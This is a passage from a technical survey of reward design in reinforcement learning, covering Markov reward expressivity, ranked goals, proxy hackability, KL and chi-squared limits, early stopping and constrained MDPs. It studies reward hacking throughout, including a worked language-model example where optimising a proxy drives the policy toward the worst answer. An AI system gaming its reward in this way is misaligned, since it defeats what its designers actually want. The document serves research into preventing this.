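David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), suggesting that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of maximising reward. In one example, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or build a company. They added that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

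Vamplew and colleagues replied that a weighted combination misses some of the trade-offs people want. An agent that learns about each goal separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one trained only on the total has to learn again. They also worried about safety, because the pebble collector reminded them of a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. With a separate score for each goal, people can see which trade-off a system made and correct it.

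The argument about inspection seems sound, but the designer still needs a rule for trading off the separate scores to choose a policy. If that rule is a weighted sum, keeping the scores separate makes the system easier to inspect and adjust but doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can select.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. One task they proved impossible to express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. The designer would accept always going north, south, east or west, but no Markov reward gives those four policies higher returns than all the others.

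In a two-room version, a robot passes through a kitchen and then a hall, turning left or right in each. The designer wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order. Let k_L and k_R be the rewards for turning left and right in the kitchen, and h_L and h_R those in the hall. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to (k_L + h_R) + (k_R + h_L). The returns of the two unacceptable ones add up to the same total, (k_L + h_L) + (k_R + h_R). So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

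Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time, and in nearly every setting they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. But a little memory solves the two-room problem. If the state in the hall includes the turn the robot made in the kitchen, the designer can reward the opposite turn.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from the designer's preferences instead. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces a set of preferences exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. (They also provide a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.) For someone designing a self-driving taxi, the conditions are roughly these:

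- Completeness: the designer can compare any two trips, or any two lotteries over trips, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if one trip is at least as good as a second, and the second as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: if a fast trip is better than a slow one, then a coin toss between the fast trip and a breakdown is better than a coin toss between the slow trip and the same breakdown.
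- Continuity: if a fast trip is better than a slow one and a slow one is better than a crash, then some gamble between the fast trip and the crash is exactly as good as the slow trip.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two possible continuations may weaken the preference between them, but can't reverse it.

The two-room task violates the last condition, because the turn in the kitchen reverses which turn the designer wants in the hall. Continuity matters most for safety. If a designer would not accept any chance of a fatal crash for a faster trip, there is no break-even point, so no finite reward fully represents that preference. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can violate both independence and continuity.

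It is less clear that a designer should want to give up continuity. Any taxi that leaves the garage might crash, so a designer who gave safety absolute priority would keep it parked. Completeness is also open to doubt, since a person may be unable to rank two options and still not consider them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as an example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparable options nor incommensurable values (values with no common measure).

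Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the strictest test, which counts a reward as expressing a task only if it puts every policy in the right order. Under that test, a designer can merge several goals into one Markov reward only if the intended trade-off is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out ranking the goals by priority, maximising the worst score, counting how many scores pass a threshold, and maximising one score subject to a minimum on another.

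A Markov reward also can't in general express caution about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed 5 points with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent takes it even if its designer would prefer the guaranteed 5. Skalse and Abate say the same limit applies to tasks about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start.

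The result depends heavily on their test. If the reward only had to make the desired policy the best one, a designer who wants one fixed action in each state could always write a suitable reward, for instance by giving 1 point for that action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate reject this looser test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward must therefore also correctly rank the mediocre policies that training produces instead.

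So the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Many of the impossible tasks become possible once the state contains enough memory, as it did for the wards and the two rooms, and Bowling and colleagues make the same point about a goal that penalises variation in the return. More memory doesn't help when there is no break-even point or when the designer can't make a comparison. Adding memory also makes the state larger, which gives the agent more situations to learn about.

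### Ranked goals

Designers who don't want to trade any safety for speed can rank the two goals instead. The agent then maximises safety first and uses speed only to choose among equally safe policies. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second.

Exact ties are rare, so a strict ranking may never get as far as the second goal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore allows some slack at each rank. The procedure starts with all policies and keeps those whose score on the top goal is within a set distance of the best. From these it keeps the ones that are close enough to the best on the second goal, and so on down the list. Here are three policies for a delivery robot:

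| Policy | Trips without damage, per 1,000 | Deliveries per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 999.0 | 2 |
| B | 998.9 | 40 |
| C | 990.0 | 50 |

A strict ranking with damage first selects A, which gives up 38 deliveries a day to avoid one damaged trip in 10,000. With a slack of 0.5, A and B both pass the first stage, and B is chosen because it makes more deliveries.

Because slack sets the cut-off relative to the best policy available, discovering a new policy can eliminate existing ones that have not changed. Suppose the robot discovers a policy D with 999.6 undamaged trips and no deliveries. The cut-off rises to 999.1, which eliminates A and B, and the robot stops delivering. A fixed threshold, such as 998 undamaged trips, avoids this, but the designer has to know what level is achievable.

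A weighted sum can also select A, if each point in the damage column counts for more than 380 deliveries. In general, with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight gives a best policy that a strict ranking would also choose. This fits the earlier result that a finite penalty can be enough to prevent failure.

But no weight reproduces the whole ranking. If the robot follows A on 98.9 percent of days and C on the rest, it averages 998.901 undamaged trips and about 2.5 deliveries. The ranking puts this mixture just above B, but a weighted sum does so only if the weight exceeds about 37,500. As the mixture's damage gets closer to B's, the required weight grows without limit. So a weight that gives the best policy the highest score will still rank some other policies wrongly, which matters if training stops early.

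Ranked goals are also harder to train on. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation works because the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the agent arrived. A threshold on total damage can break this condition, because a robot that has already used up its allowance should drive more carefully than one that hasn't. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods for ranked tasks as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to such tasks. Some of these methods produced agents that couldn't reach the goal.

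Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, are more optimistic. They drop the continuity condition and obtain rewards that are ranked lists of numbers. With these rewards, unlike with constraints, the best policies keep many of the useful properties they have with a single reward. The two papers probably differ because Shakerinava and colleagues assume that preferences over the future don't depend on the past, an assumption that thresholds on running totals violate.

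*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several dimensions that picks out that set. This would include the set of acceptable policies in the two-room task. However, the paper gives no algorithm for checking its general conditions.

A ranking also makes mistakes in the top goal more harmful. If the cleaning robot's first goal is a floor on which its sensor sees no dirt, covering one more dirty square with a rug counts for more than any number of deliveries to the bin.

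### Checks on paper

A designer can find several of these faults with arithmetic before training. For example, suppose a robot has to reach a door 20 squares away within 40 steps. It earns 50 points for reaching the door and 2 points for each square it moves closer. It loses 1 point per step, 5 points for scratching a wall and 10 points for a crash, which ends the episode. For simplicity, there is no discounting.

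A robot that moves one square forward and one back earns a 2-point bonus and loses 2 points to the time penalty, for a total of zero. It won't circle forever, but because the bonus has cancelled the time penalty, it has no incentive to hurry. Subtracting 2 points for each square of retreat makes the loop lose 2 points again. The designer also has to reset the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including after a crash or at the time limit.

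It also helps to rank a few complete episodes by preference, including some failures, and compute their returns. Suppose the robot has used 19 steps and finds the door locked. It loses 21 points if it waits out the remaining 21 steps and 11 if it crashes, so it crashes, like the delivery robot in the previous section. A reward for arriving could have stopped that robot from crashing, but this one cannot earn the 50 points for arriving, so the crash penalty has to rise above 20. Correcting the progress bonus would not have exposed this fault, which is in the main reward.

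Designers can run the same check on saved episodes. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains language models to search, caps a helper bonus at 0.25 so that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. It also counts how often different bonus sizes reversed the ranking of 3,840 saved runs.

Each pair of terms also implies an exchange rate. This robot will scratch a wall whenever that saves more than five steps, which the designer may not have intended. A later section describes what researchers found when they calculated these rates for published driving rewards.

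If no weights seem to produce the policy the designer wants, one possible reason is that a random mixture of other policies, such as a coin toss between two of them, has a better average score on every goal. The designer can check for such a mixture by comparing the candidate policies' scores on each goal. If one exists, no positive weights will select the wanted policy, and the designer has to decide whether average scores are what matters.

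To test for missing memory, the designer takes two acceptable ways of doing the task and swaps their second halves at a point where both are in the same state. If a swapped version is unacceptable, as it is in the two-room task, the state needs to include something about the first half. For small environments, the algorithms from Abel and colleagues do this kind of check systematically by comparing the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them in a single action. They either return a suitable reward or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is suitable in all of them, so a designer who plans to use the robot in a second building should repeat the checks there.

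## Theory: when a proxy reward can be gamed

Proportionate penalties and consistent goals don't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. The cleaning robot's sensor counted dirt under a rug as clean floor, and rescaling the count would not have fixed that. For designers who have only a proxy, theorists have worked out when a higher proxy reward can mean a lower true reward, how bad the result can get, and how much limiting training can help.

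### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises its return while lowering the true return. With J for a policy's expected return, the proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

The definition covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones, because nobody knows in advance which policies training will pass through or where it will stop. The definition also allows a proxy to give two policies the same score even if one is truly better.

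The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The table compares three policies under the true reward and two proxies.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that counts two rooms never reverses the true ranking of two policies, although it does not distinguish between the first two policies. In this house, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe as long as the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than any single room it counts.

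That safety disappears if the robot can vary its routine. Suppose it cleans only the attic on nine days out of ten and the whole house on the tenth. It then averages 1.1 per day on the two-room proxy and 1.2 in true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day gives 1 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. Switching from that routine to the mixed one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

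### Why almost every proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. The result applies when all stochastic policies are considered, that is, policies that may choose their actions at random. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding potential-based helper rewards to it gives an equivalent proxy.

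A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which the return rises. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some movements from one policy to another raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

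For example, suppose the true reward gives 1 point for each visit to either of two rooms, while the proxy gives 1 point for the first room and 0.9 for the second. Replacing 105 visits to the second room with 100 visits to the first raises the proxy by 5.5 and lowers the true reward by 5. The set of all stochastic policies always contains two policies that differ in this way, because it leaves room to change the visit counts slightly in any direction. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that rarely act at random, doesn't prevent this, because both restricted sets still allow small changes in every direction.

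When a set of policies is finite, there are gaps between them, so a designer can start from the true reward and change the proxy's direction until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. The resulting proxy is unhackable on that set, but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This works for the set of all deterministic policies, though the leeway can be small. One environment with two states and two actions has four such policies, and for each ranking that a reward can produce, exactly one pair can tie without making the reward trivial.

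*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. This rules out sets of only two policies, where a proxy can only tie the policies, rank them correctly or reverse them. The paper also extends the impossibility result to training in simulation. Even with a perfect reward, an inaccurate simulator will usually rank some pair of policies the wrong way round, and here restricting training to a finite set of policies doesn't always prevent this.

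A neural network can change its behaviour by tiny amounts, so the impossibility result is the more relevant one for current systems. But it shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. The proxy that undervalues the second room by a tenth is hackable, yet training on it might still produce a very good policy. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward fails the test because solving climate change would score nothing on it, although a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit, but it does not give the size or probability of the loss.

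### Harms that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how large the loss can be when a proxy is incomplete. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

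They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no score can fall below 0, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7. The true total is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two scores reach 1, and ending at about 14 when those two reach 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

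The loss in this example is modest because the scores stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true reward can fall below any level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when every attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. For example, a factory controller that ignores pollution can keep adding to it, whereas a robot can break a vase only once.

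One remedy is to make the system leave every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain. But this requires protecting things the designer may never have listed, and it can rule out useful changes. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, so a system that had to preserve them could not improve anything.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The designers could reward revenue and engagement while those are scarce, then stop or switch when all four scores reach 5. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't damage attributes the proxy omits for no gain. Without the second assumption, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to turn the system off immediately.

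The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones an employer can easily measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this result to argue that reward hacking is unavoidable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the real goal. It also points out that a developer, unlike an employer, can inspect a reward model and calculate what it responds to.

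Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more alarming conclusion about rewards that score only outcomes. Their agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed proxy. They define a catastrophe as a true reward below a threshold, which is set no higher than what an agent with no knowledge could achieve. Under their conditions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe would need an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe because serious harm takes skill. For instance, a coding agent acting at random could hardly get a change to an energy grid's software accepted.

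Marklund and colleagues' result depends heavily on one of its conditions, that expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal leads to nearly worthless outcomes. A reward model trained on many human judgements is not arbitrary, so the main question is whether those judgements carry enough information. Marklund and colleagues argue that they do not. But they also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, which agrees with the content example, where stopping halfway was best.

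### KL divergence and the reference policy

Limiting how far the policy moves from a reference policy is another way to stop partway through optimising the proxy. People usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have already seen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Chance under reference policy | Acceptability (true reward) | Proxy reward |
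|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy correlates well with acceptability (about 0.88). But the third answer, which is rare and the worst of the three, has the highest proxy reward. A policy trained only on the proxy would learn to give that answer every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

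The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and a reference policy Q, it is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. It is zero when the policies are identical, and grows as P gives more weight to answers that were rare under Q. Always giving the first answer has a divergence of log(1/0.49), or 0.71, while always giving the third has log(1/0.02), or 3.9. People often call it a distance, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it isn't one in the strict sense. For example, swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

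The penalty for drifting away from the starting model is usually this divergence times a number λ, the multiplier. The best policy under this penalty takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by e raised to the power of (proxy reward ÷ λ), and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three answers, this gives:

| Multiplier λ | KL divergence | Share of third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
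|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At first the policy mostly replaces second answers with first ones, which improves the true reward. Once few second answers are left, the proxy can rise further only if the policy gives the third answer more often. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives fairly general conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as pressure on the proxy increases. Under those conditions there is a single best level of pressure, but it cannot be found from the proxy column alone.

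### When a KL limit fails

The proxy in this example can never exceed 0.64, but some rewards have no upper bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL limit can fail completely for these rewards if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an answer with a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference, except that 1 percent of the time it gives an answer with a proxy reward above 1,000. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer with a proxy reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003. A policy can therefore raise the average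 proxy reward by any amount within any KL limit. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward stays close to the reference policy's, because the policy has hardly changed.

This trick requires a large KL divergence when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, both versions have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward and error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

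Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. The three answers have bounded rewards, which rules out heavy tails, but the true reward still falls as λ approaches zero because the worst answer has the largest error. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared light-tailed. They think a similar link between error and quality explains why other researchers still saw true reward fall.

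They tested two open reward models. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails in these models or others.

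Upper and lower limits on the reward prevent this particular failure. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 already has such limits, though a model can still cheat to get the 1. But for a trading system, extreme gains and losses are part of the true reward, and cutting them off would teach the system to ignore them.

### Correlated proxies and a stricter distance

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues changed both the definition of reward hacking and the distance measure. They call a proxy reasonable if its correlation, r, with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. Always giving the third answer is therefore reward hacking, but improving the true reward by less than hoped is not.

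They also replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) under the new policy, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows slowly when the policy makes a rare answer much more common. χ² is about 100,000 for the first heavy-tailed policy above and about 100 million for the second.

With this distance, they can guarantee a minimum change in true reward:

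true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the reward's standard deviation under that policy. A policy that always gives the first answer has a χ² of about 1, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.09, compared with an actual gain of 0.16. A policy that always gives the third answer has a χ² of 49, and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.37, close to the actual loss of 0.34.

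A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies choose in each state. Small differences in action can add up over many steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy whose doses were each only slightly smaller than the reference policy's let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

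The reference policy in that simulation had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy without a limit lowered it to −599. The best KL limit on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the reference policy, while the best χ² limit on states and actions gave −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. When a chatbot writes a single answer, comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by the states and actions they visit, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that work over many steps.

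Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the setting that gave the highest true reward, so these figures show what a well-chosen limit can achieve. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose a setting that way. The formula suggests a value for the multiplier, but it depends on r, which the designer also has to obtain. The formula also gives no useful guarantee for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because χ² is then infinite.

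*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) supports the move away from KL. It proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded for one class of heavy tails. Rényi divergence is a related measure that also penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL does.

### Stopping early

A designer can also end training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of visit counts to work out when to stop. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat faces. Training starts inside this shape and moves in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and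 follow that face, and each turn may send it in a direction that lowers the true reward.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A step is certain not to reduce the true reward only if its angle to the proxy is at most 90 degrees minus θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the path turns more than 60 degrees away from the proxy. Beyond that angle, each unit of movement gains less than half as much proxy reward as it would in the direction of the proxy. In general, training should stop when the gain falls below sin θ times the gain in that direction.

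In small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops this early because it has to prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule can stop too late to prevent the fall.

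### Improving the proxy instead

A KL penalty was still the most widely used safeguard of this type in 2026, according to Lambert's textbook. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last resort, because the penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy without correcting the proxy. The paper notes that some large training runs with rule-based rewards have succeeded without a KL penalty.

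Whether a limit helps seems to depend on the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. A KL penalty greatly improved training with the ordinary model but made it worse with the cautious one, presumably because the cautious scores already discouraged the answers the penalty was meant to prevent.

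*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and aims for a weaker guarantee than the one Skalse and colleagues proved unattainable. Under its assumptions, the repaired proxy is unhackable when only two policies are compared, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. Training could still pass through worse policies, but if it reaches that best policy, the developer will not have raised the proxy while making the system worse.

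## Theory: what a constraint adds to a penalty

With a penalty, the designer decides how heavily harm counts against reward and has to accept whatever amount of harm results. A constraint lets the designer limit the amount of harm directly, and the weight needed to meet that limit is found during training. People often know one of these figures without knowing the other. A warehouse manager may know how often the walls can be repainted, but not how many extra deliveries would make up for a scuff mark.

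### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task. It lists the states and actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each step. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the theory of tasks that also have costs, which the agent counts separately from the reward. With one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that

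maximises J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 points a trip but leaves four scuffs on the walls. The slow one earns 6 points and leaves none. The budget is an average of one scuff per trip. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, it averages 4p scuffs and 6 + 4p points. The budget limits p to a quarter, so the best policy takes the fast route on one trip in four and earns 7 points on average.

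No fixed penalty reliably teaches the robot to do this. With a penalty of λ points per scuff, the fast route earns 10 − 4λ points and the slow one earns 6. If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the fast route and makes four times as many scuffs as the budget allows. If λ is above 1, it always takes the slow route and leaves the budget unused. If λ is exactly 1, both routes earn 6 points, so every mixture of them earns the same.

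The solid shape of possible visit counts from the previous section explains why. Its corners are policies that never act at random. A fixed penalty changes only the direction in which the agent optimizes, so the best point is always a corner or, in a tie, any point on an edge or face. A limit on cost removes part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie partway along one of the original edges, where it represents a mixture of policies. Return and cost are both weighted sums of visit counts, so a designer who knows the environment can find that point with linear programming, which computers do efficiently.

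The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains these results in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). One result, from Altman's book, is that at least one optimal policy chooses actions at random in no more states than there are constraints. With one constraint, the robot therefore needs to choose at random in at most one state. Szepesvári notes that people may still object to random decisions, because they are harder to explain and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

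### How the multiplier finds the price

The usual way to train with a constraint is to combine the reward and the cost in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ can lower L without limit, so only policies within the budget can achieve a high L at every value of λ.

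Training alternates between the two. It finds a good policy for the current price, measures that policy's average cost, and then changes the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the price moves. Going over budget raises the price, staying under lowers it, and the price never falls below zero. With η = 0.15 and a starting price of 0, the robot's training goes like this:

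| Round | Price λ | Value of fast route | Value of slow route | Best route | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | +3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 8.2 | 6 | Fast | +3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 6 | Fast | +3 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 4.6 | 6 | Slow | −1 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 5.2 | 6 | Slow | −1 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 5.8 | 6 | Slow | −1 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 6 | Fast | +3 |

Round 7 repeats round 3, so from then on the robot takes the fast route in one round out of four. Over each cycle, it averages one scuff and 7 points per trip, which is the best possible result. But the policy in any single round is wrong. A developer who stops after round 3 gets a robot that always takes the fast route, while stopping after round 4 gives one that never does.

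The table assumes that the robot settles on its best route before each change in the penalty weight. Szepesvári argues for the opposite, with the penalty weight adjusting much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slower of the two settled down, so the policy kept swinging between extremes when the penalty weight was slower. Szepesvári found that nearly all the papers that use two speeds make the penalty weight the slower one, but had not seen a complete proof that making it the faster one works.

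Damping the multiplier updates can also stop the oscillation. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows this on the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Every fixed penalty gives 0 or 90 degrees, and the basic multiplier update never settles, but a damped version converges to 30 degrees.

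Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for the square of the gap between cost and budget. When the Lagrange multiplier is 1, the robot's objective becomes 7 − k(4p − 1)², where k sets the size of the added penalty, and its only maximum is at p = ¼. The added penalty depends on the average over many trips, so the designer can't write it as a fixed reward for each trip.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier never stops growing. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating such growth as a warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

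### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For any penalty weight λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the best return within the budget. For the robot, L is 10 − 3λ on the fast route and 6 + λ on the slow one. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 7. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best return within the budget. Both are 7 here, so the gap is zero.

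*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero for limits on averages in general, provided that the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is not obvious, because the return is a complicated function of the policy and such problems often have a gap.

The proof averages the visit counts of the best policies for two different budgets. Some third policy has these average counts, so its return and budget use are exactly halfway between those of the first two. The curve of best return against budget therefore never bends upwards, and its slope at the chosen budget is the right penalty per unit of budget used. The robot's best return is 6 + d for a budget d between 0 and 4, so each extra scuff allowed adds one point.

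Paternain and colleagues concluded that constraints and fixed penalties produce the same set of trade-offs. Two years later, the same four researchers showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that this equivalence can help little in practice. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the remaining time as possible in a room between them. It can't stay in the room for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is an optimal solution.

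A policy earns 1 point per step in the room and λ₁ or λ₂ points per step in the two areas. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the room, so it can't spend a third in each area. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays in that area permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. The theorem guarantees that the right multipliers give the right *value* and that the policy the designer wants is among the best under them, but not that training will pick that policy from those that tie.

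Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy the current penalty weights as an input and continuing to update them after training ends. Each weight then records how far the robot has fallen behind on the corresponding limit. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages are guaranteed to meet every limit, and the return is close to the best possible. Another option is to pick at random among the policies saved during training, but with large neural networks this means storing many copies of the network.

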